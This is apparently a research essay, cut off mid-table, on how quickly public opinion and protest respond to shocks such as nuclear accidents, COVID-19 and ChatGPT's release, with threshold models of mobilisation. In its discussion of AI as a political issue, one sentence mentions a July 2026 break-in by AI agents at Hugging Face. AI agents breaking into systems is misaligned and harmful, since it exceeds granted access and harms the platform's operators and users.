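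People who are already worried also have less room to react. In the German panel, 53% of Green Party supporters were very concerned about the environment before Fukushima, and the accident didn't increase that share.

Bauer and colleagues put more weight on collective memory. In the 11 countries with data on both accidents, the fall in acceptance after Chernobyl correlated at 0.84 with the fall after Fukushima. They argue that people understand a new accident through the images and stories they remember from earlier ones. This is plausible, but a lasting feature of a country, such as having many weakly committed supporters, could also produce the correlation. Memory also can't be the whole explanation, since reactions to Three Mile Island didn't predict reactions to either later accident.

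Bauer and colleagues' other main finding is that a recent recovery in support may be fragile. Across 23 countries, after adjusting for factors such as national income, acceptance tended to fall most after Fukushima where it had risen fastest between 1996 and 2010. They interpret this as disappointment after high hopes. Another possibility is that recent converts are the easiest supporters to lose. The result isn't very secure, because a simpler comparison across 31 countries weakly suggests the opposite.

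Trust in government doesn't explain the differences between countries very well. After Chernobyl, 63% of French people thought their government wasn't telling the truth, but opposition there rose by only 12 points. In West Germany, where opposition rose more, about 60% of people considered the federal government and other official institutions at least partly trustworthy. Trust seems more useful for explaining differences between individuals. Renn reports that surveys in both Germany and the United States found a clear link between people's confidence in public institutions and their attitude to nuclear power.

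Disagreement among officials and experts may have made the reaction to Chernobyl worse. European governments set different safety limits, so shops in Switzerland could sell milk that Germany would have banned, and even German states disagreed with each other. Nearly a third of Germans trusted both pro-nuclear and antinuclear sources, which gave them contradictory advice. Only 15% expected the fallout to harm their own health, yet more than 70% wanted to ban nuclear energy or at least freeze it. Renn explains this by saying that people took out their confusion and anger on the technology, but they might equally have been worried about other people or about the next accident.

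In the United States, by contrast, industry and much of the media quickly settled on one message. Bisconti recalls that within a week of the accident, newspapers carried an advertisement in which the industry explained that American plants, unlike Chernobyl, had containment structures. By the end of May, 66% of Americans remembered hearing about differences between Soviet and American plants. The message may have limited the rise in opposition, but about 70% still believed that a similar accident could happen in the United States. The small amount of fallout explains the mild American reaction at least as well as the message does.

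### How support recovered

Over longer periods, attitudes to nuclear power depend heavily on whether people think they need it. After Three Mile Island, West German support returned within a year to at least its earlier level, which Renn attributes to the oil crisis that followed the Iranian revolution. In one poll during California's rolling blackouts in 2001, 59% of the state's residents supported expanding nuclear power. Bisconti argues that perceived need has mattered more than any of the accidents. That explains trends over several years fairly well, but it can hardly explain how British opposition rose by 22 points in two months.

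American support for nuclear power has recovered since its low point in the 2010s. The American Nuclear Society's *America's voting public shows inertia on climate change* reports that support rose from 33% in 2013 to 44% in 2024 in a long-running survey by Stanford University and Resources for the Future. In Bisconti's polls, support was above 75% for four years in a row up to 2024. Bisconti's figures are much higher, but support in both series is high compared with their earlier results.

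Trust in plant safety recovered much more slowly than opposition had grown after the accidents. In Bisconti's polls, the share of Americans who gave nuclear plants a high safety rating rose from 35% in 1984 to 57% in 2021, an average of about 0.6 points a year.

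## How the start of the COVID-19 pandemic changed opinion and behaviour

The COVID-19 pandemic wasn't a technological shock, but it gives a rough upper limit on how far a whole population can change its priorities and habits within weeks, because the virus threatened almost everyone, the news reported cases and deaths daily, and governments told people exactly what to do.

### Two months to become the top problem

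Gallup (2020) tracked the share of Americans who named the coronavirus or another disease as the country's most important problem:

- February: no more than 1% of Republicans, independents or Democrats
- March 2–15: 13%
- April 1–14: 45%
- May 1–13: 40%
- May 28–June 4: 20%

Few issues have ever reached the April figure. In the previous two decades, Gallup had recorded 46% for terrorism a month after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and 58% for the economy in November 2008.

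China locked down Wuhan on January 23, so Americans had at least ten days of alarming news from abroad before the February poll, but hardly any of them put the virus first. The rise to 45% took ten weeks or more from the Wuhan lockdown, or about a month from early March, when the virus was spreading in the United States. Most of the increase may have come in the second half of March, when Gallup wasn't asking the question.

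As mentions of the virus rose, mentions of other problems fell. Between March and April, healthcare fell from 11% to 6%, immigration from 8% to 2% and the environment from 5% to 2%, which fits Wlezien's finding that problems compete for the same answers.

Another sudden event then drew public attention away from the virus. In a Gallup poll that began three days after George Floyd's murder on May 25, the share of Americans naming race relations as the country's most important problem rose from 4% to 19%, the highest since 1968, while the share naming the coronavirus halved. Public priorities can therefore start to shift faster than they did in March 2020 if an event is sudden and captured on video. The response to the pandemic was more unusual for its size than for how soon it began.

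The share of Americans who saw COVID-19 as the top problem also fell much further than the share who worried about it. In late June 2020, 76% were at least somewhat concerned that they or someone they knew would catch the virus, according to the Societal Experts Action Network's *COVID-19 Survey Summary* (2020), a weekly digest of polls. A year later, Gallup found that only 8% still named it as the top problem.

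### People stayed home before governments told them to

Phone location data show, to within a week, when behavior changed. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) used these data to count customer visits to 2.25 million American businesses. Visits fell by 60% between the first week of March and the week of April 12, and much of the fall came before most stay-at-home orders began.

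Goolsbee and Syverson estimated how much the orders contributed by comparing businesses within the same commuting area but under different rules. In the Quad Cities, for example, the Illinois towns had an order and the neighboring Iowa towns did not. Customers stayed away on both sides of the border, and the orders explained only about seven of the 60 percentage points by which visits fell. In an earlier comparison, between counties with and without an order, the orders appeared to cut visits by about half. That estimate was misleading because a local outbreak both frightens customers and pushes officials to act.

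Fear of infection seems to explain much of the rest. Visits fell more where more people had died locally, and customers moved from busy shops to quieter ones in the same industry. When some places lifted their orders, visits recovered by only about 5%.

Officials still influenced behaviour, mostly through what they told people. Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Tracking Public and Private Responses to the Covid-19 Epidemic*, found that the average time Americans spent at home rose from 9.1 hours a day on March 1 to 13.9 on April 14. They estimate that it would have reached only 11.3 hours without state emergency declarations, which would make the declarations responsible for a little over half of the increase. This seems to contradict Goolsbee and Syverson because the two studies looked at different policies. An earlier version of Gupta and colleagues' paper found little evidence that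 stay-at-home orders had kept people at home. Announcements made before those orders had larger effects. News of a state's first case, an emergency declaration or a school closure reduced movement by 1–5% after five days and by 7–45% after twenty.

People therefore did most of their adjusting after officials told them the danger was serious but before anyone compelled them to change. Even then, the effect took two or three weeks to build up.

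### Whether lockdowns raised trust in government

Trust in government also rose within weeks, and researchers disagree about the cause. Bol, Giani and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of COVID‐19 lockdowns on political support*, happened to have an online survey running in 15 Western European countries from March 2 to April 3. Seven of them began a strict national lockdown during that time, from Italy on March 13 to the Netherlands on March 24. The researchers could therefore compare answers from before and after each lockdown. In simplified form, their model is

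trust = α + β × lockdown + γ × deaths + ψ × days

- α is the starting level, which can differ between countries.
- lockdown is 1 for people who answered after the lockdown began and 0 for everyone else, so β is the effect of the lockdown.
- deaths is the country's official number of COVID-19 deaths on the day of the answer, and γ is the effect of each death.
- days is the number of days since March 2, and ψ is the change in trust per day from any other cause.

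The lockdowns raised trust in government and satisfaction with democracy by about 3% of the answer scale, and support for the party of the prime minister or president by about four points. Closing schools or workplaces had no such effect. Neither the number of deaths nor the passage of time had a statistically significant effect, so Bol and colleagues concluded that people were rewarding governments for a necessary decision rather than simply rallying behind their leaders in a crisis.

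Dominik Schraff disputed this in *Political trust during the Covid‐19 pandemic* (2021). Using a Dutch household survey from March 2020, he found that the lockdown effect disappeared once he allowed trust to rise along a curve instead of a straight line. For example, suppose trust over four weeks goes 50, 51, 53, 57, speeding up along with infections, and a lockdown that has no effect starts just before the fourth week. A straight line through the first three weeks predicts about 54 for the fourth, so a model based on it would show a lockdown effect of about three points.

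In Schraff's data, the number of infections predicted trust much more reliably. People's views of the economy and their trust in other people, which normally go together with political trust, mattered less as the virus spread. He thinks anxious people were clinging to their institutions instead of judging the institutions' performance.

Schraff's objection is serious because Bol and colleagues' model assumes a linear trend, while infections were growing exponentially. But his data come from a single country, and another Dutch study reached the opposite conclusion. Using a long-running panel, Oude Groeniger, Noordzij and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Dutch COVID-19 lockdown measures increased trust in government and trust in science* that the lockdown measures raised trust in government by 18%. Infections and restrictions increased in the same few weeks, so comparisons within one country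 can't separate their effects well.

The timing of the rise in trust is much less disputed than its cause. *Political attitude change over time following COVID-19 lockdown* cites studies that found higher trust within the first three weeks of Denmark's lockdown and the first 18 days of New Zealand's. But the increase was much smaller in France, where the response to the pandemic was more polarized, than in Austria, according to *The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity*. In the United States, 44% of people approved of President Trump's handling of the pandemic in late March, almost the same as his overall approval of 43% (Pace, Fingerhut and Weissert, 2020, *AP-NORC poll*).

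### How quickly the support wore off

Britons' trust in their government fell within two months. King's College London (2020) found that 69% of people trusted the government to control the virus on April 1–3, about a week after the lockdown began, and 51% did on May 20–22. According to Ipsos' *New survey shows reduction in confidence in Government's Coronavirus response*, the interviews took place before it was widely reported that the prime minister's chief adviser had traveled to Durham during the lockdown, so that scandal can't explain the drop. The Reuters Institute's *Trust in UK government and news media COVID-19 information down* shows that the share of people who considered the government a trustworthy source of information about the virus fell by a similar amount, from 67% in mid-April to 48% in late May.

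After rising at the start of the pandemic, trust in Austria came close to its normal level within a few months, but the rise lasted longer elsewhere. In a German panel study described by the University of Oldenburg, average trust in political institutions rose from 2.37 to 2.55 on a four-point scale in the first year of the pandemic and declined later. In the Netherlands, the share of people who trusted the government fell from 69% at the start of the pandemic to 29% a year and a half later (Snel, Engbersen and colleagues, 2023, *Een longitudinale studie naar het afgenomen vertrouwen gedurende de coronapandemie*). Trust fell at much the same rate among people of every education level and background. As trust fell, discontent with the government's measures grew and, in the later phase, people felt less threatened by the virus.

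American support for restrictions held up for about a month and then fell quickly. In polls by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 78% of Americans favored stay-at-home orders in late March and 80% did in April. Support fell to 71% by April 30–May 4 (Chase and Swanson, 2020, *AP-NORC poll*). It was about 60% later in May and 50% in mid-June, according to an Associated Press story carried by the television station WSLS (2020). Support for limiting gatherings to ten people fell less, from 84% in March to 59% in June. Republicans turned against the orders sooner than Democrats did. Overall support may have fallen partly because states were already lifting their orders and infections had slowed.

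The first sizeable American protests against the restrictions came when public support for the restrictions was near its peak. *Large majorities of Americans support keeping stay-at-home policies for now* (McCarthy and Jacobson, 2020) reported on April 22 that protesters had gathered at several state capitals in the preceding days, about a month after early orders such as Illinois's on March 20. Thousands of people rallied outside Michigan's capitol in April, and hundreds returned two weeks later, some carrying guns. *AP-NORC poll* (Beaumont and Fingerhut, 2020) described the protests as "small pockets" in a country that overwhelmingly supported the orders. In early May, 55% of Americans disapproved of the protests and 31% approved.

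A small group with a strong grievance can therefore mobilize within about a month, even when four in five people disagree with it. The protesters' grievance was the official response, not the virus itself. A strict emergency measure against AI could provoke similar protests from people whose work or business depends on AI.

### What made the response fast, and whether AI would share it

Personal risk, daily counts, clear instructions and visible action by officials probably helped people react so quickly to the pandemic. A sudden advance in AI would share some of these features only in part.

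Personal risk seems to have mattered a great deal. Hegewald and Schraff found in *Who rallies around the flag?* that Dutch political trust rose especially strongly among older people, who were in most danger from the virus. People's expectations about their own risk apparently mattered more than whether they knew somebody who had been infected. In early April, only 14–29% of Americans knew somebody with the virus, depending on the poll. In polls collected by the Societal Experts Action Network, that share had grown considerably by mid-May, while the share who were very concerned about infection had fallen from 50% to 45%.

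This is somewhat encouraging for AI, because it means a warning shot wouldn't need millions of victims, though it would still have to convince people that they might be next. An AI attack on hospitals or banks could do that, but news that a model had learned to carry out research by itself probably couldn't, even if experts considered it more dangerous.

People could see from daily case counts whether the danger near them was growing. In June 2020, in states where new cases had risen by at least 50% in a week, the share of people visiting friends or relatives fell from 52% to 44% within two weeks. The share visiting hairdressers and spas fell from 19% to 13% in the states with the largest increases, but rose from 10% to 19% in states where infections were falling. AI has no comparable measure, because although developers publish test scores, people can't tell from a higher score how much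 more danger they are in than a week earlier.

The instructions were simple, and people believed that following them would help. In June, 87% of Americans thought that ordinary people's actions had at least a fair amount of effect on the spread of the virus. Staying home also protected the person who did it, even if nobody else joined in. People worried about advanced AI can't protect themselves this way, since canceling a subscription doesn't make a powerful system less dangerous to them. Their options, such as protesting or joining a boycott, only work if many others take part. The 60% fall in shop visits is therefore a poor guide to how quickly people would act on AI, and the rise in salience is a better one.

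Visible official action is the easiest of these features for a government to supply. It could declare an emergency or order a developer to stop training a model within days of an incident, and the American data suggest that an emergency declaration can convince people that a danger is real. Voter support for the government is less certain. Bol and colleagues argue that strict action can itself create support, while Schraff attributes the support to fear of a visibly growing threat. If Schraff is right, a government that acted on AI before the public was afraid would have to act without that support.

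## What the release of ChatGPT did to public opinion of AI

The release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 harmed nobody, unlike a reactor accident or a new virus. Its developer, OpenAI, chose the date and let anyone try the chatbot for free. It took some months for Americans to become more worried about AI, and more than three years after the release few of them treated it as a political priority.

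### The first two months

In a Pew Research Center poll conducted 12 to 18 days after ChatGPT's release, 38% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 37% in November 2021. The 2021 question was worded differently, but a large reaction would still have been obvious. The share did not jump until the next poll, in summer 2023, when it reached 52%.

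Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks the whole series down by age. The figures are the percentage who were more concerned than excited:

| Poll | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
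| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Eight weeks after the release, Monmouth University (2023) found that 41% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good to society and 9% expected more good than harm, largely unchanged from its 2015 poll. The interviews took place on January 26–30, according to Kwak's *Only 1 in 10 Americans Say "AI Will Be Beneficial"*. Views could have improved and then worsened again between the two polls, but Pew's December result makes that less likely.

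Many people hadn't heard much about ChatGPT yet. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *The public supports regulating AI for safety*, notes that 60% of people in the Monmouth poll had heard of AI products such as ChatGPT. But Marist Poll's *Artificial Intelligence & ChatGPT* (2023) found that 62% of Americans still knew little or nothing about the chatbot as late as March 20–23.

On Twitter, by contrast, people seemed to grow more critical of ChatGPT in the two months after its release. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users between the release and February 1, and found that the tone changed mostly because more skeptical people joined in, not because early users changed their minds. People in programming and mathematical jobs tended to start tweeting early and to be positive,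 while people in writing jobs tended to start later and to be more doubtful. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) found that interest in AI rose dramatically after the release, while overall sentiment toward it didn't shift significantly.

### When the worry arrived

Pew's samples represent all adults, whether or not they talk about AI, so the rise in concern it measured can't have the same explanation as the change on Twitter. In Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023), concern rose from 31% to 47% among people who had heard a lot about AI, and from 39% to 58% among those who had heard a little. The share who had heard a lot grew by only seven points.

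Between Pew's two polls, OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, on March 14, 2023. About a week later, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems, and more than 1,000 technology leaders soon signed it. At the end of May, leading researchers and the heads of several AI companies signed a one-sentence statement warning that AI could cause human extinction.

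*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) asked representative samples of Americans the same questions in November–December 2021 and April–May 2023. The share who thought that AI might harm them personally rose from 51% to 59%, and the share who thought it might harm future generations rose from 69% to 75%. If these fears, like Pew's measure, barely changed before the end of 2022, most of the increase came within about six months of ChatGPT's release.

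That assumption is quite uncertain, because the two surveys asked different questions and because in June 2022 a Google engineer had made headlines around the world by arguing that the company's chatbot was sentient. Still, together with the Monmouth poll, the evidence suggests a lag of roughly two to six months between ChatGPT's release and a clear change in attitudes.

People also came to see AI as more capable. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating of AI's ability to think analytically rose from 63 to 67. About one in five people believed that some existing AI is sentient, and that share didn't change significantly.

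Acceptance of AI also fell in Switzerland. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 1,500 Swiss people in early 2022 and another 1,500 in July and August 2023, asking how acceptable it would be to use AI in seven kinds of decision. The share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 23% to 30%, and the share who wanted humans to decide without any AI rose from 18% to 26%. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven cases. Because the surveys were about a year and a half apart, they can't show when in that period opinion changed.

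### The release, the warnings and personal use

ChatGPT could have made people more worried in at least three ways: by showing them what AI could do, by prompting experts to issue warnings, or by giving users bad experiences. The polls can't fully separate these effects, but bad experiences seem the least likely explanation.

In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) report an experiment they ran in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age people in the United Kingdom who all had ChatGPT accounts. Everyone did three office-style tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complicated text. The researchers encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to. Those encouraged to use it became more likely to think that AI would benefit them and society, and less likely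 to see it as a threat to humanity or to want government limits on it. They were no more afraid of losing their jobs, but they became more supportive of social policies that protect other people.

The experiment measured attitudes right after a session of about half an hour, so it can't show the effect of a year of use. But personal use could hardly have moved national opinion much in 2023. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 18% of US adults had used ChatGPT that year. Even if trying it had made each of them 20 points more likely to worry, the national figure would have risen by less than four points.

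The warnings fit the timing better. On April 3, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The question mentioned the open letter and its signatories' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 69% were in favor. When YouGov asked about a pause without mentioning the letter, 58% were in favor and 23% against, according to AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of about 28 surveys. Reading about an expert warning seems to add around 11 points to people's support for a pause, at least when they answer the question. The 58% support without the letter could mean that the public was already inclined to agree with the warnings, or just that people tend to favor caution when a pollster offers it.

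News coverage could have spread both the demonstration and the warnings. In Switzerland, the share of news articles mentioning AI tripled. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that coverage of AI grew and became more negative after the launch, based on an analysis of headlines in major newspapers. Most plausibly, the release turned AI into a running news story, and GPT-4 and the warnings then made the story more alarming. If so, part of the lag was the time experts took to respond, since the open letter came 16 weeks after the release. A second shock could change attitudes faster if experts had their warnings ready.

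### A slower turn in 2025 and 2026

Americans then seem to have become more relaxed about AI for a while. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

The best evidence on when this reversal began comes from a survey that runs every day. Since April 18, 2024, Jones (2024), in *Support for AI Development*, has asked 11 new people a day how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". He scores the answers from −3 to +3 and, in one analysis, fits two straight lines that meet at a turning point. The model can be written as

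support = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

- a is support at the start.
- t is the time since the start, in years.
- T is the date of the turning point, which the computer chooses to fit the data best.
- b is the yearly change before the turning point.
- c is the change in slope at the turning point, so support changes by b + c per year afterwards.

In the best fit to data up to May 2026, support rises by 0.41 points a year on a seven-point scale until April 18, 2025, then falls by 0.98 points a year. The standard error of the date is 19 days, so the true turning point could easily be a month earlier or later. The fall is only about 0.02 points a week, much slower than the jump in concern that British polls on nuclear power showed after Chernobyl. Jones calls this analysis speculative, and his respondents come from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so they don't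 represent the country perfectly.

Other polls show the same decline but date it less precisely. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share with no opinion fell by seven points and the share expecting more good fell by four, so people who had been undecided may account for much of the increase. The Washington Times (2026) reported in March that 57% of registered voters in an NBC News poll thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, while 34% thought the opposite.

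No single event obviously explains the decline, but worries about jobs grew at the same time. In the Quinnipiac polls, the share of people expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. The share expecting job losses rose from 73% to 79% in Gallup's polls between 2025 and 2026, and from 64% to 71% in Pew's between 2024 and 2026. This worry can build gradually, as people hear about layoffs or see what new models can do.

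Young adults changed their views the most. The share of 18- to 29-year-olds telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Pew's overall figure hardly moved in these years, partly because age groups moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Pew also lets people answer that they are equally concerned and excited, while Quinnipiac makes them choose one, so Quinnipiac's question is more likely to detect a small shift among people with mixed views.

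Public opinion of AI declined even as more people used it. The share of Americans who use ChatGPT reached 44% in February 2026, more than double the 2023 figure. However, in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years, compared with 54% of non-users. This gap may exist partly because people who dislike AI avoid it, so it doesn't prove that using AI makes people like it.

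Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people twice, in February–March and June–July 2026. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, well within the margin of error. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. Attitudes to a local, concrete issue can therefore change quickly while people's general view of AI stays the same.

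### Worry without priority

AI was not close to being a leading political issue in any of these years. In the polls that AI Impacts reviewed in 2023, fewer than 1% of Americans named AI as the most important issue. In one of Anthis and colleagues' surveys that summer, 72% of people agreed that AI safety was "one of the most important issues in the world today", but they could agree with that without ranking AI above any other issue.

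In 2026, most voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction still didn't rank it as a top issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3. It found that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and a quarter of all voters thought so but didn't put AI among their top two issues. Only around 7% of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with 6% of all voters.

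Some of these fears are probably not very deep. AI Impacts found that answers about extinction depend heavily on the question. The median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 1% in one survey and 15% in another. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a set of polls from late 2025 and early 2026, found that in March 2026, 56% of people were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year, but only 52% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job at all. Mentioning AI seems to make people express more worry.

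Even sincere worries about AI have to compete with other problems. Blue Rose ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance to voters, although it had risen more than any other issue in the previous year. It had overtaken guns, climate change and abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*. But the cost of living was becoming more pressing too. Americans could name up to five priorities for the government in AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), and 43% mentioned their personal finances in December 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. In Wlezien's formula, an issue's score can rise every year without the issue ever ranking first.

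Most people also expected AI to harm others rather than themselves. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed Americans were concerned that it would make their own jobs obsolete. By contrast, COVID-19 became the country's top problem within weeks, partly because most people could imagine catching it.

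Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger will stay theoretical until voters see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then move fast. He compares AI to abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but it wasn't clear how badly this would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it in 2022. The analogy is imperfect because the court's decision was a single event with an obvious culprit, while job losses from AI may be gradual and hard to attribute. The July 2026 break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was closer to the kind of event he means, though it directly affected few voters.

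Data centers already affect people more directly. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their community. When asked about possible reasons, 72% of these opponents chose electricity costs and 64% chose water use. Many voters who would never name AI as the country's biggest problem may therefore come to oppose it over the cost of living.

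## How an event leads people to protest

Most people who worry about a technology never protest against it. The sociologists Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema studied a Dutch community before and after a peace demonstration in The Hague in 1983. About three-quarters of the residents agreed with the demonstration's aims, but only a tenth intended to go and 4% went. A sudden event can make more people agree with a cause within days, but getting them to act takes several more steps, and some events never lead to action.

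### From a grievance to a group

A protest usually starts with a grievance. Snow (2022), in *Grievances, Individual and Mobilizing*, uses the word for both the conditions that trouble people and the feelings that go with them, such as fear and resentment. Many grievances build up over years, but an accident can create one within hours. The sociologist Edward Walsh called this a "suddenly imposed grievance" in his 1981 study of the communities around Three Mile Island. Koopmans and Duyvendak (1995), in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, report that he found a strong increase in anti-nuclear activity around nearby Harrisburg after the accident. According to Almeida (2019), a threat can also intensify a grievance that people already have.

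People then need to find each other. Most new protesters come through friends, relatives or groups they already belong to, but some join without knowing any activists. In 1995 James Jasper and Jane Poulsen explained how this happens with the idea of a "moral shock", an event or information that outrages people so much that they look for a way to act. In their survey, fewer animal rights protesters than anti-nuclear protesters said that family, friends or earlier activism had brought them in. Wrenn similarly writes in *A Month of Vegan Research* that most people become vegan because they know other vegans, and that a moral shock may persuade people who don't know any.

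People around Three Mile Island were drawn into protest both through social networks and by the accident itself. Cable, Walsh and Warland (1988) compared activists from four local groups that formed after the accident. In two of the communities, recruitment depended less on established social networks. Where people had no movement to join, the accident itself seems to have been a more important reason for becoming involved.

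Even so, few of these activists had to invent anti-nuclear protest. Three Mile Island Alert formed in 1977, two years before the accident, according to its *Press Packet*. That same year, members of the Clamshell Alliance occupied the site of a planned nuclear plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, then refused bail and continued their protest for two weeks in the armories where the state held them. About three dozen similar groups formed around the country over the next twelve months, according to Downey's *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity* (1986). *Emergence of Interest Groups* (1985), a report on radioactive waste, cites Walsh's view that groups form more easily when "an organized protest ideology is already available".

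New groups still needed months to do anything complicated. One, PANE, sent a truckload of members to Washington to meet lawyers in August 1979, five months after the accident. By September it had decided to argue that the authorities should take residents' psychological stress into account. It announced a court victory in its newsletter in January 1982 (PANE (1982)), but the Supreme Court overturned the ruling the following year.

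Social media has probably sped up recruitment. *Black Networks Matter* used survey data on the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests and found that weak ties between people outside the movement helped the mobilization grow from a small start to a national scale. Black people mobilized one another online and drew in friends of other races by describing their own encounters with racism. Mobilization over an AI incident could spread through the same kind of ties, but far fewer people would have personal experiences to describe.

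### Why similar crowds can behave differently

People also watch what others do before they join in. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) assigns each person a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act even if no one else has, while someone with a threshold of 50 waits for 50 others.

A person's threshold is the number of others who must be protesting before that person joins. If 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts to protest. The person with threshold 1 then joins, those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the chain continues until all 100 are protesting.

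If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the instigator still starts protesting, but nobody is willing to join a single protester. The protest ends with one person. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, a difference no poll could detect.

Granovetter wrote the process as

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

where r(t) is the share of people taking part at step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. Participation stops growing when F(r) = r. In the second crowd this happens at 1%, because only one person in the hundred has a threshold of 1 or lower.

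In this model, a shock could make protest spread faster. If an accident frightens everyone equally and lowers each threshold by 10, with 0 as the minimum, 11 people in the first crowd start at once, 22 are active after the second step and 33 after the third. Everyone has joined after ten steps instead of 100. The second crowd reaches 100 people just as quickly, because its missing threshold no longer matters. An existing organization can have much the same effect by bringing people who will turn up whatever anyone else does.

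Real people are less consistent than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced the fixed threshold with a probability of taking part:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

- T is the person's threshold, as a percentage of the group.
- L is the percentage already active.
- m sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds. The higher it is, the closer the model comes to Granovetter's.

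At m = 0.2, a person with a threshold of 2 who sees one protester has a 45% chance of joining. The second crowd has two such people, so the chance that at least one of them joins at the next step is about 70%. In simulations, this small amount of randomness removed most of the unpredictability that Granovetter found. It also let some protests start without a committed instigator, which Macy and Evtushenko suggest may help explain surprises such as the Arab Spring.

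A single missing person is therefore unlikely to stop a large protest. Granovetter's broader point, that what people want doesn't determine what they do together, is more secure. If all 100 people have a threshold of 1, each is extremely willing to act and needs only one other person to act first, but under his rules nobody ever does because nobody will start.

Seeing others take part can also discourage people from joining. *Understanding participation dilemmas in community mobilisation* describes a study of party activists before a major European election. Activists who learned that their colleagues planned to canvass more than they had expected canvassed less themselves. This is more likely when people care mainly about the result and think others will achieve it without them.

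### How soon people marched after nuclear accidents

Large protests followed all three nuclear accidents, but at very different times:

| Accident | Protest | Time since accident | Approximate turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 28, 1979 | Washington, May 6, 1979 | 5½ weeks | 65,000 or more |
| Three Mile Island | New York, September 23, 1979 | 6 months | almost 200,000 |
| Chernobyl, April 26, 1986 | Rome, May 1986 | 5 weeks or less | 150,000 to 200,000 |
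| Chernobyl | Brokdorf, West Germany, June 7, 1986 | 6 weeks | tens of thousands |
| Fukushima, March 11, 2011 | Four German cities, March 26, 2011 | 15 days | more than 200,000 |
| Fukushima | Tokyo, July 16, 2012 | 16 months | 75,000 (police) to 170,000 (organizers) |

The turnout figures are rough, as the Tokyo estimates show, but the dates of the protests are reliable. The protests did not grow and shrink with public attention. The New York rally was larger than the one in Washington, although it took place four months later. By then organizers had had time to plan a week of events, including concerts by famous musicians.

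Germany's fast response to Fukushima also depended on earlier organizing. The government's decision in 2010 to extend the life of the country's reactors had already drawn large protests. On March 12, 2011, the day after the earthquake, about 60,000 people formed a human chain between Stuttgart and the Neckarwestheim nuclear plant, but the organizers had planned it long before the accident. Because a large and active movement already existed, the two weeks it took to mobilize is a poor estimate of how long people without one would take.

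Japan had far more reason to be alarmed, but its protests peaked more than a year later. Weekly demonstrations outside the prime minister's office were fairly small until June 2012, when the government decided to restart two reactors at the Oi plant, which gave people a specific decision to oppose. Public opinion had barely moved in the first month, but by then it had had time to turn against nuclear power.

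### Why Chernobyl led to mass protest in some countries and not others

Chernobyl is a better test than a single national case because news of the same accident reached many countries at once. Koopmans and Duyvendak counted anti-nuclear protests from 1975 to 1989 in West Germany, Switzerland, France and the Netherlands, using one national newspaper per country. Where turnout estimates differed, they used the highest. This exaggerates the size of the protests, but probably by a similar amount in each country.

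| Country | Anti-nuclear protest after Chernobyl | Planned nuclear share achieved by 1988 | Participants per million people, 1975–89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | surge in protests and turnout | 72% | 26,000 |
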